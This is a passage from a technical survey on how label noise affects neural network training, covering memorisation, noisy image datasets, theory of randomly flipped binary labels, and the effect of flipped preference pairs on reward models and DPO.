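The change from learning to memorising is less clear-cut than the proofs suggest. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong learned most of the wrong labels between the 10th and 30th passes through the data. Yet throughout the first 50 passes, the gradients from the mislabelled examples were nearly as large in total as those from all the clean ones. This means that wrong labels act on the weights from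 the beginning, but it doesn't refute Chatterjee, because large gradients can still cancel if they point in different directions.

Researchers also disagree about what happens late in training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that Chatterjee's reasoning applies only at the very beginning, when the network still gets most examples wrong, because after that a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the overall gradient. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), which develops the coherent-gradients theory further, holds that the gradients of mislabelled examples are too weak to interfere with those of correctly labelled ones, even if training continues to convergence.

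Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that memorisation late in training can increase test error. In their model, a two-layer convolutional network classifies artificial images, each made of a patch that indicates its class and a patch of random background. At the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every training image to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later it memorises the backgrounds of some mislabelled images. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the test error then reaches at least 10%.

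This confirms the two-stage picture for a network that learns its own features, a case earlier theory had mostly left out. But the test images in the proof reuse backgrounds from the training images, with some added noise. Han and colleagues chose this set-up to imitate misleading features that recur in real data. The proof doesn't establish the same harm for images with entirely new backgrounds.

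In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) present the strongest challenge to the usual advice on early stopping. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, plus 1,400 pictures of cars with fixed random labels of "cat" or "dog". As expected, the test accuracy of small and shallow networks eventually fell as they fitted the cars. Larger and deeper networks showed almost no such fall, and reached their best test accuracy after fitting every random label. The result was similar when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars, and with other common training methods.

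Early stopping can fail to help even when noise does harm, because the noise may lower accuracy throughout training. The noise in the cat and dog labels was also fairly mild. With two classes, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, so the share of wrong labels was far below the levels at which Liu and colleagues saw their largest gains. It seems safest to conclude that early learning is real, but that the damage from later memorisation depends on the network and the amount of noise.

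Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also worked out exactly when stopping early helps in a simpler model, a kernel method. A kernel method predicts from similarities to the training examples and, unlike a network, doesn't learn its own features. In their setting, one component of the kernel learns a rule that holds across examples. The other can change the output for a single training example while leaving predictions elsewhere almost untouched. Let R be the strength of the rule component relative to the other, and f the share of random labels. Early stopping helps only if

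R > 1/√(π/(2(1−f)²) − 1)

The threshold is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are. Below it, test error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label. A kernel exactly at the threshold, trained until it fits every label, does better than any other kernel in the family, no matter when training stops for the others.

Memorisation can therefore be harmless if the model stores exceptions separately from the rule. Arpit and colleagues had guessed something similar about networks with spare capacity. But Boncoraglio and Zdeborová assume this separation in their theory and leave open how a deep network might acquire it.

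### The most common label and the (K−1)/K threshold

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, set the details of training aside and considered what a network learns in the limit of unlimited data. In symmetric noise, each label has a probability ν of being wrong, and the K − 1 wrong classes are equally likely. Let t_k(x) be the probability that an image x truly belongs to class k, which allows for ambiguous images. The chance that its noisy label is k is

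q_k(x) = (1 − ν) t_k(x) + (ν/(K−1)) (1 − t_k(x)) = ν/(K−1) + (1 − νK/(K−1)) t_k(x)

The first term of the last expression is the same for every class, and the second is the true probability times a constant. If that constant is positive, the classes stay in the same order, so the most probable true class is also the most probable noisy label. The constant is positive when ν < (K−1)/K, which allows any noise rate below 90% with ten classes.

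Suppose a smudged digit is a 4 with probability 70% and a 9 with probability 30%. With 80% noise, its label is "4" 16.7% of the time, "9" 12.2% of the time and each other digit 8.9% of the time. The differences are a ninth of their original size, but "4" is still the most likely label. Adding α uniformly random labels per clean label gives a noise rate of ν = α(K−1)/(K(1+α)), which is below the threshold for every finite α, so in principle no dilution ratio is too high.

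The network still has to learn these probabilities. Priebe and colleagues used earlier proofs that certain networks are consistent, meaning that their estimates approach the actual probabilities of the labels they are trained on as the number of training examples grows without limit. When a consistent network is trained on noisy labels, its estimates therefore approach q_k. The class with the highest q_k also has the highest t_k, so the network's error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, without any correction for the noise.

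The consistency proofs cover only some networks with fewer weights than training examples, and some larger ones with a suitable starting point, step size and number of steps. Priebe and colleagues nevertheless found that ordinary convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 lost accuracy only slowly until the label noise approached 90%.

When an image is ambiguous, asymmetric noise can change which label is most common. Suppose an image is a 4 with probability 55% and a 9 with probability 45%, and annotators label a fifth of all 4s as "9" but make no other mistakes. The label is then "9" 56% of the time, even though the image is more likely to be a 4. When an image's class is certain, any pattern of noise is tolerable if the correct label remains the most common. Most handwritten digits are clear, which is probably why structured noise did so little damage in Rolnick's experiment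 until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. Priebe and colleagues tried an extreme version in which all mislabeled images of a class got the same wrong label. The threshold then drops to 50%, and their networks stayed accurate until the noise was close to that level.

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many labels and guarantees nothing at any given sample size. It gives no rate of convergence, so a network could need ten thousand labels or ten trillion. The network trained with 80% noise scored 54%, even though that noise level was below the 90% threshold. A network that has memorised its training set gives nearly all the probability to each image's recorded label, so its estimates for those images are far from q_k.

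Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, derived a finite-data bound for a method that makes no correction for noise and picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the n noisy labels. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the excess error is at most of order (1/κ)√(V/n), where V measures the complexity of the available classifiers and κ is the share of the correct class's lead that remains in the noisy labels. For uniform dilution, κ = 1/(1+α). In the worst case, no method can improve much on this dependence on κ and n. For a large network, V is usually too large for the bound to predict accuracy usefully, but the bound does show how the amount of data needed grows with noise.

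### Which explanation fits which observation

Cancellation best explains the effects of batch size and learning rate, since the theory of unlimited data includes neither. It also explains why training on heavily diluted data starts in the right direction. The plurality argument explains where learning must fail, and why structured noise is tolerable almost up to that point. Together they explain most of what Rolnick and colleagues saw on MNIST, where repeated images left little room for memorisation.

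Early learning matters more when each image has one fixed label. It explains why accuracy can rise and then fall during a single run, and why a network can classify mislabelled training images correctly before it fits their wrong labels. It doesn't explain why the networks of Zhang and colleagues still classified new images better than chance after fitting every wrong label. The best candidate explanation for that is that a network stores exceptions separately from the rule, but so far the evidence for this in deep networks is indirect.

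The large difference between architectures is the least understood result. Rolnick and colleagues trained a perceptron and a convolutional network on MNIST, and the convolutional network was far more accurate, even though cancellation and plurality apply equally to both. The proofs of early learning concern linear models or networks with one or two layers, so they can't explain the deeper convolutional network's advantage.

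## From artificial noise to real labelling errors in image datasets, 2018 to 2026

Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct label and added noisy ones. Developers more often train for many passes on a fixed set of images, some of them mislabelled. Classifiers can then lose a lot of accuracy at noise levels well below the theoretical limit, and human labelling errors can do more damage than the same number of randomly generated ones.

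### Training to the end on a fixed dataset

In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) compared their own training method with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They replaced a share of the 50,000 training labels with random classes and trained an 18-layer residual network for 300 passes through the data. A random class is sometimes the right one, so replacing 90% of the labels leaves 19% correct. The results for ordinary training were:

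| Labels replaced | Labels still correct | Highest test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 55% | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| 80% | 28% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| 90% | 19% | 42.7% | 16.8% |

With half the labels replaced, the network's accuracy fell by more than 20 points between its best pass and the end of training. With 40% structured noise, which relabelled deer as horses and swapped the labels of cats and dogs, accuracy peaked at 85.0% and ended at 72.3%. The peaks are somewhat optimistic, because finding the best pass requires clean test labels.

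In every row, the final accuracy is within three points of the share of correct labels. A classifier that copied the label of the most similar training image would score about the same, because the copied label would be correct as often as the training labels in general. A classifier that learned the most common label for each kind of image would do far better.

The bottom row has nearly the same proportions of correct and wrong labels as Rolnick's hardest CIFAR-10 test, in which accuracy reached 85%. One important difference is that Rolnick's training set had about 100,000 correct labels, compared with 9,500 here.

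### Whether more data helps

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their test error as the number of training examples grows without limit while the noise rate stays the same. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing (1 − 1/K for K classes), and tempered if it settles somewhere in between.

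They trained a wide residual network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipped a share of the labels, and continued until the network had fitted every label. With more training images, the test error levelled off above zero. It rose by about one percentage point for each extra point of label noise, much as in the table above. Networks trained on all ten classes were tempered too. However, networks trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs came close to benign when training was stopped at the best moment, with low error even at sizeable noise levels.

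The theorem of Priebe and colleagues doesn't cover networks that fit every label, since more data brings more wrong labels for them to fit. The evidence comes from experiments on datasets of moderate size, so larger models or other tasks may behave differently. The experiment with animals and vehicles is the closest of the image experiments to flipped preference pairs, because it has only two classes.

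*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that test performance can get worse and then better again, both as networks get larger and as training goes on. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Deep double descent*, test error peaks around the size at which a network can only just fit its training set. This is probably because such a network has no spare capacity for the wrong labels. Label noise makes the peak higher, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes in reviewing this work. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise fitted almost none of the wrong labels. In networks large enough to fit the whole training set, test error rose and then fell during training.

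*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reports a strong recovery in fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% noise, even after they had fitted every label. The networks learned the mislabelled images after the clean ones, and their activations for the two groups grew further apart in the outer layers. This is more direct evidence that a deep network can store exceptions separately from the rule, but it doesn't establish that the separation caused the recovery. The paper calls the result benign overfitting, a looser use of the term than Mallinar's, because a recovery on one dataset doesn't show that the error would approach R* with more data.

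### Wrong images from the web

Real labelling errors have causes, unlike the random labels that are convenient for experiments. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, built a test with real errors at controlled rates. They searched the web for images of each class in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five people checked each image. The researchers then replaced up to 80% of the original training images with web images that the checkers had marked as wrong for their class. For comparison, they made versions with uniform noise at the same rates.

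The table shows the highest and the final test accuracy at 40% noise. Some networks started from random weights, and others from weights already trained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Starting weights | Uniform noise | Web noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | Random | 56.9%, then 43.5% | 64.5%, then 54.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet | Pretrained | 81.6%, then 61.0% | 80.7%, then 74.0% |
| Stanford Cars | Random | 40.4%, then 37.2% | 77.4%, then 76.9% |
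| Stanford Cars | Pretrained | 69.3%, then 56.8% | 82.2%, then 81.4% |

Web noise did less damage than artificial noise in almost every comparison, and the difference in final accuracy was often large. Results were similar in a control experiment where all the training images came from the web, including the correctly labelled ones.

Jiang and colleagues suggested that web errors are milder because the wrong images resemble the right ones. A search for "ladybug", for instance, returns flies and other bugs. Many of the wrong images also belong to none of the dataset's classes. Rolnick's experiment with added CIFAR-100 images had already shown that such images do less harm.

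With web noise, accuracy fell much less after its peak, which led Jiang and colleagues to suggest that networks may not learn the general pattern first when the noise is of this kind. The small fall is weak evidence for that, because it would also occur if memorising these images did little harm. Either way, early stopping can help less. Jiang and colleagues' own noise-handling method raised peak accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 16.3 points at 50% uniform noise, but only 2.4 points at 50% web noise.

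### Wrong labels from people

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The resulting datasets are CIFAR-10N, with three labels per image, and CIFAR-100N, with one.

For each set of labels, they also generated artificial noise with the same confusion rates between classes. If workers labelled 10% of deer "horse", the artificial set also had 10% of deer labelled "horse", but those deer were chosen at random. The table compares 34-layer residual networks after ordinary training. With clean labels, these networks scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

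| Labels | Share wrong | Accuracy, human noise | Accuracy, matched artificial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote of three | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst of three | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Human errors were more harmful here, by 4 to 9 accuracy points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on CIFAR-100. The "worst" set exaggerates ordinary error rates, since it uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one. The gap also depended on the training method. With DivideMix it was below half a point on CIFAR-10, and with early-learning regularisation human noise was slightly less harmful than artificial noise. Both methods try to limit memorisation, which suggests that much of the extra harm in ordinary training comes from memorising wrong labels.

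Jiang's and Wei's groups got opposite results, but they made different comparisons. Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with uniform noise, and many of their mislabelled images came from outside the dataset's classes. Wei and colleagues compared human errors with structured noise, and every image belonged to one of the classes. "Natural noise" therefore covers very different kinds of error, and the noise rate alone doesn't predict how much damage they do.

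### Why errors that depend on the image are harder to average out

Let T_ck(x) be the chance that an annotator gives the label k to an image x whose true class is c. When the class is clear, the correct label has a plurality for that image if

T_cc(x) > T_ck(x) for every wrong class k

Under uniform or structured noise, T is the same for all images of a class, so the condition holds for all of them or for none. Under instance-dependent noise, the condition can hold on average but fail for some kinds of image.

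Suppose annotators label 200 out of 1,000 deer photographs "horse". If the errors fall at random, every kind of deer photograph is labelled "deer" about 80% of the time, and a network can learn the right answer. Now suppose the overall error rate is still 20%, but all 200 errors fall on the 250 photographs in which the antlers are hidden. Four fifths of those photographs are then labelled "horse". A network that learns the most common label for each kind of image will classify all 250 as horses, and so misclassify a quarter of the deer. Adding more photographs labelled by the same people would only reinforce the mistake.

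Such errors don't cancel in the gradient either, because all 200 push the network in the same direction, as a real pattern would. This fits Wei's observation that networks became highly confident on mislabelled images more readily with human noise than with artificial noise.

To test whether human errors depend on the image, Wei and colleagues divided the images of each true CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar pictures and compared the groups' error rates. The rates varied far more than expected by chance (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), and the effect was significant for every class except "automobile". Jiang and colleagues give the example of a Honda Civic in their car images, which is easily mistaken for a Honda Accord from the side but rarely from the front.

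The workers also tended to mislabel the same images. Each of the three CIFAR-10 labels was wrong about 18% of the time. If the errors had been independent, at least one label would have been wrong for 44% of images, but the actual figure was 40%. A majority vote would have been wrong for at most 8.3% of images, but it was wrong for 9.0%. Voting still halved the error rate, so most individual mistakes were not shared. In trials for CIFAR-100, where the classes are harder to tell apart, combining three labels helped less.

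In CIFAR-100N, the pine tree, shrew and streetcar classes each had a wrong label that workers chose more often than the correct one. But some disagreements with the official labels were not really mistakes. For example, workers tended to choose "man" for photographs of a man holding a flatfish, which were officially labelled "flatfish".

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the images it classifies with 70% confidence. Label noise can severely damage calibration without changing any top-1 predictions.

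At a uniform noise rate of 80%, a network that learns the exact label frequencies assigns an unambiguous image of a 4 a probability of only 20% for the label "4". This is far too low, although the network still predicts the correct label. Solving the formula of Priebe and colleagues for the true probability recovers the correct value of 100%. This correction requires an accurate estimate of the noise rate, and at high noise it magnifies any error in the network's probabilities.

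Memorising noisy labels makes a network overconfident. Li, Socher and Hoi found that, after only ten passes of ordinary training under 40% structured noise, the network gave such high probabilities to the recorded labels that their method could no longer use the loss to separate clean examples from noisy ones. They added a penalty for confident predictions to prevent this. A developer who plans to act only on high-confidence predictions therefore needs to check calibration as well as accuracy, which requires some clean labels.

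### Errors in the test labels

The accuracies above assume that the test labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this assumption for ten popular datasets. They used trained models to flag labels that looked wrong, then showed flagged examples to five paid workers each. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. By this measure, the error rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for the ImageNet validation set. Experts who spent longer on each image also found errors among ImageNet images the models had not flagged, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%.

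Errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are too rare to affect the noise experiments much. On ImageNet, removing the identified errors left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. The ranking was very different on just the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these images when Northcutt and colleagues used the original wrong labels, but 29th when they used the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

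This reversal is partly arithmetic, since a prediction that matches a wrong label can't also match the corrected one. But the models had not trained on these images, so the larger ones must have been better at predicting the labelling mistakes, which is possible only if the mistakes follow a pattern. Larger networks tended to be more robust in Rolnick's experiments, where the errors were random and had no pattern to learn. When errors are systematic, greater capacity may instead help a network reproduce them. Northcutt and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had learned the pattern from the training labels or whether developers had favoured models that matched the errors in the validation set.

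### Pretrained vision models

Many developers now adapt a pretrained model instead of training one from random weights. Jiang and colleagues had already found that this helps with noisy labels. With 80% uniform noise on Mini-ImageNet, pretraining raised peak accuracy from 26% to 76%. But accuracy fell to 20% as training continued, so pretraining didn't prevent memorisation. The test also favoured pretraining, because Mini-ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, on which the network had already trained with mostly correct labels. On Stanford Cars at the same noise level, pretraining raised peak accuracy only from 3% to 16%.

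Prompt tuning adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to a new task by training a small set of input vectors while leaving the model's own weights fixed. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that mislabelled images produce disproportionately large gradients during this process, which can override what CLIP learned in pretraining.

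Mislabelled examples strongly influence a pretrained model from the first step of training because of how the cross-entropy gradient works. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 95%. A correct label then raises that class's score with a gradient of magnitude 0.05, while a wrong label raises the wrong class's score with a gradient of magnitude close to 1. One wrong label therefore has about as much effect as 20 correct ones. A network with random weights reaches this stage only after it has learned the pattern in the data.

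The proposed remedy applies softmax twice, which makes the gradient almost vanish when the model predicts an answer with near certainty. It needs no extra settings and was the most robust method in the paper's comparisons across a range of datasets. But when the pretrained model is confidently wrong, the same mechanism suppresses the effect of the correct labels that would have fixed the mistake.

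## The theory of flipped binary labels, 1988 to 2026

Most of the image experiments used ten classes or more, whereas a preference pair has only two possible labels. Long before anyone trained a language model on such labels, learning theorists showed that learning is possible when labels are flipped at random at any rate below 50%. But the number of examples needed rises steeply as the rate approaches 50%, and a given share of wrong labels does far more damage with two classes than with ten.

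### Learning from a teacher who makes random mistakes

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied yes-or-no labels. In their example, a new customs official learns to recognise smugglers on sight. During training the official searches every traveller and notes who is smuggling. Some of these notes are wrong, because a search can miss contraband or find contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. Angluin and Laird assumed a constant flip rate ε, meaning that each label is wrong with the same probability, whoever the traveller is and whatever the other labels are.

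Suppose the official has a list of M possible rules, one of which is correct. If the labels are perfect, the official can pick any rule that agrees with every example, because a bad rule soon contradicts one. A single wrong label can break this method, since the correct rule may then contradict an example too. Angluin and Laird therefore chose the rule with the fewest disagreements.

To see why this works, take a rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The disagreement rate is

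d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)d

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share ε of the labels. If ε is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often. With clean labels, a rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers disagrees with 10% of the labels, and the correct rule disagrees with none. With 30% of the labels flipped, the rates are 34% and 30%. The flips shrink the gap from ten percentage points to four, a factor of 1 − 2ε = 0.4.

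The official has to estimate these rates from a sample, and the random error of an estimate from n examples shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A gap 0.4 times as wide therefore takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many examples to detect. Angluin and Laird's proof gives a sufficient number. For the chosen rule to be wrong about at most a share a of travellers, except with probability δ, it is enough to have

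n = 2 ln(2M/δ) / (a²(1 − 2ε)²)

Laird later improved the dependence on a from 1/a² to 1/a. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends that result to infinite families of rules, for which the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the family's Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of its complexity.

At ε = 50% the labels carry no information, and no method can work. Above 50% they are informative again, but the rule that fits them best is the opposite of the true one. The official doesn't need to know the flip rate in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate of any rule on the list is an estimate of it. But finding that rule can be very slow. Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-complete even for some very simple logical rules. Developers of neural networks avoid this search by reducing a smooth loss step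 by step, which doesn't guarantee that they will find the best rule.

The result also depends on the errors being random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts random errors with those chosen by an adversary. With random flips at any fixed rate below 50%, many efficient algorithms can reach any accuracy below 100%, given enough examples. If an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, the noise rate limits how low the error can go, however much data there is.

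The correct label has to be in the majority for each kind of case, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of case, both of which should be labeled "yes". The first kind makes up 10% of cases and has a flip rate of 60%. The second makes up 90% and has a flip rate of 48%. Overall, 49.2% of labels are wrong, yet the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels answers "no" for the first kind.

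Flip rates may also differ between the two classes. Priebe and colleagues quote a 1992 result by Lugosi, by which an uncorrected classifier's error can then settle at

1 + 2|ε₁ − ε₂| / (1 − 2 max(ε₁, ε₂))

times the lowest possible error. With rates of 20% and 30% that is 1.5 times, even with unlimited data. Preference pairs partly escape this problem. A rater who tends to favour whichever response comes first makes more errors when the better one comes second, but a reward model scores each response without knowing its position. If developers randomise the order, the two rates average out.

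### Two classes against ten

With ten classes, wrong labels can be split among nine incorrect classes. If annotators mislabel 40 of 100 pictures of a 4 and spread the errors evenly, each wrong digit gets four or five labels, while the correct one gets 60. With two classes, all 40 errors go to the one other class, so each flipped label cancels one correct label and the count is 60 to 40.

The table extends this comparison to other noise rates. Its figures come from the definition of uniform noise, not from an experiment. The lead is the frequency of the correct label minus the frequency of the most common wrong label. The information is Guan's measure of how much one label reveals about the true class, given here in bits. A label that is always correct carries 3.32 bits with ten classes and 1 bit with two.

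| Share of labels wrong | Lead, ten classes | Lead, two classes | Information, ten classes | Information, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.97 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 1.08 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 80% | 0.11 | −0.60 | 0.06 bits | 0.28 bits |

When 40% of labels are wrong, a ten-class label keeps about a third of its information, while a two-class label keeps only 3%. When 80% are wrong, a two-class label is informative only to someone who knows that most labels are reversed. A network trained on these labels without correction will learn the wrong answer.

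Voting among annotators corrects fewer errors with two classes than with ten. Suppose several annotators label the same item independently, each is wrong 40% of the time, and the most common label wins, with ties broken at random. With ten classes, seven annotators produce the correct label about 94% of the time. With two classes, seven annotators produce it 71% of the time, and reaching 94% requires about 60 annotators.

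The share of wrong labels a network can tolerate depends on how many different wrong labels the errors can spread over, not on the number of classes. This is why the limit for Priebe's networks fell from 90% to 50%, the limit for two classes, when all the mislabelled images of a class got the same wrong label.

"Robust to 80% wrong labels" on an image dataset therefore gives no reason to expect robustness to 80% flips, or even to 40%.

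### Converting dilution into flips

The image results still lead to a prediction for flips, provided that one compares the right quantities. Rolnick and colleagues diluted each correct label with α random ones. With two classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so the share of wrong labels is α/(2(1+α)). Setting this equal to ε gives

1 − 2ε = 1/(1 + α)

This conversion follows directly from the definition used by Rolnick and colleagues, who had no reason to make it because none of their datasets had two classes. A set of 100,000 preference pairs with a flip rate of 30% is statistically the same as 40,000 pairs with guaranteed correct labels and 60,000 with labels chosen by coin toss.

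The conversion also turns Angluin and Laird's cost into a function of the dilution ratio, since 1/(1−2ε)² is the same as (1+α)².

| Flip rate ε | Equivalent α | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 1.5 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 4 | 25 times |
| 45% | 9 | 100 times |
| 49.5% | 100 | about 10,000 times |

The dilution of 100 that made the MNIST result famous corresponds to a flip rate of 49.5%, where labels are barely better than coin tosses. Gao and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy, which corresponds to a dilution ratio between 0.67 and 4 and is mild compared with the image experiments. On this reasoning, reward models should tolerate flips at that rate if they are trained on enough pairs.

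Preference datasets have a fixed size, however, so each flip replaces a correct label with a wrong one. By the same formula, 100,000 pairs are equivalent to about 16,000 clean ones at a flip rate of 30%, 4,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 45%. The loss of accuracy depends on how much worse a reward model becomes when its training set shrinks by that factor. If 16,000 clean pairs would do almost as well as 100,000, then flipping 30% of the labels should do little visible harm.

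The MNIST counts allow a rough check of the squared growth in required training data. From α = 10 to α = 50, the training set that Rolnick's network needed grew 23-fold, close to the formula's (51/11)², or 21.5-fold. But this comparison uses only two measurements from one network on one easy dataset.

Two classes are somewhat harder than ten at the same level of dilution. The correct label leads each rival by 1/(1+α) in both cases, but with two classes every label goes to one of the two competitors, so chance is more likely to reverse their order. At α = 9, separating the correct label from one particular rival takes between three and four times as many labels with two classes as with ten. Ten classes lose some of this advantage because the correct label must beat nine rivals at once.

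### What flips do to a Bradley-Terry reward

A reward model's scores imply both which of two responses is better and how often raters should prefer it. Flipped labels distort that frequency even when they don't change which response scores higher.

Let m be the true reward margin between two responses, so that raters without extra errors would prefer the better one with probability σ(m). If a share ε of the labels is then flipped at random, the recorded frequency is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m). The reward-model loss is lowest when the model matches this frequency, and the margin that does so is

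m′ = log[ ((1 − ε)eᵐ + ε) / (εeᵐ + 1 − ε) ]

Three properties follow for any flip rate below 50%. The new margin is positive whenever the old one is, so the pair keeps its order. A small margin is multiplied by about 1 − 2ε. The new margin can't exceed log((1−ε)/ε), however much better the preferred response is. The values in the table are calculated from the formula, not measured, and show what a model should learn from unlimited data.

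| True margin | 10% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

The ceiling is the two-class version of the gap found earlier for image classifiers, where random labels limited the correct class's score to log(1 + K/α) above the other classes' scores. With K = 2 and α = 1.5, that formula also gives 0.85. Shen and colleagues found that trained reward models' predicted preferences similarly moved towards 50% as the flip rate rose.

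Strictly, the ceiling applies to each pair on its own. Suppose three responses A, B and C are each 3 units better than the next, raters compare every pair equally often, and 30% of the labels are flipped. The formula gives margins of 0.76 for A over B, 0.76 for B over C and 0.84 for A over C. No set of scores can produce all three, because the first two have to add up to the third. The best compromise keeps the responses in order, with neighbours 0.54 apart and A 1.09 above C, which is more than the ceiling. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that annotators typically compare a given response with only one other, so the data rarely contains three responses that have all been compared with each other. But a network also ties together the scores of similar responses, so the scores of a real reward model will reflect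 some compromise of this kind.

When data is limited, smaller margins also make ranking errors more likely. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that estimation error reverses the ranking of a pair when it is larger than the pair's margin. For close pairs, flips at rate ε multiply the margin by 1 − 2ε and leave the random error about the same, so restoring the ratio of margin to error takes 1/(1−2ε)² times as much data.

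### Whether the size of the margin matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to put responses in the right order, so any transformation that preserves the order is harmless. This is true for best-of-N, because the method ignores how far ahead the highest-scoring response is. Random flips would then only increase the amount of data needed.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the scores themselves. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training slows down when the reward variance is low, meaning that the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the language model is likely to produce. As the variance falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse of the variance's cube root. They also proved that a reward model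 with a perfect ranking but a low variance can train a language model more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparison between reward models also assumes a simplified language model with a separate adjustable score for every response. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the main conclusion.

If flips at a rate of 30% multiplied every margin by 0.4, the variance would fall to 0.16 of its former value, and Razin's lower limit on the training time would rise by a factor of 1.8. Many developers undo a uniform shrinkage without thinking about label noise, because they rescale the rewards to a standard spread before training. Without rescaling, the shrinkage has the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution depends on r/β, the reward divided by the penalty's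 weight, so multiplying r by 0.4 is equivalent to multiplying β by 2.5.

The same calculation applies to DPO. With β = 0.5 and a true margin of 1.5, training on clean labels should multiply the odds of "blue" against "green" by 20. With 30% of the labels flipped, it should multiply them by 2.8. The model moves in the right direction but by much less, unless the developer lowers β.

Flipped labels shrink large reward margins proportionally more than small ones, and rescaling can't repair this. This can matter because, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains, knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that one style of answering always produces a reply with a reward of 1.5, while a more ambitious style produces a reply worth 4 half of the time and one worth 0 the other half, for an average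 of 2. If a reward model learns both rewards by comparison with the reply worth 0, with 30% of the labels flipped, it gives the safe reply 0.52 and the excellent one 0.81. The ambitious style now averages only 0.41, so reinforcement learning would favour the safe style, even though the reward model still puts every pair of replies in the right order.

### Disagreement that carries information

Some disagreement among raters can make preference data more informative, because the rate of disagreement indicates how much better one response is than another. If every rater prefers "blue" to "green", the labels show only that "blue" is better. If 82% do, the difference in their scores under the Bradley-Terry model is about 1.5.

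*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if raters choose between two sequences of actions with Bradley-Terry probabilities, unlimited comparisons determine the size of the reward differences as well as their order. Perfectly consistent raters reveal only the order, so their labels fit more possible reward functions than the noisy labels do. For a related reason, Sun and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons between responses of fairly similar quality, because their bound on the error of an estimated reward difference grows without limit as raters approach unanimity.

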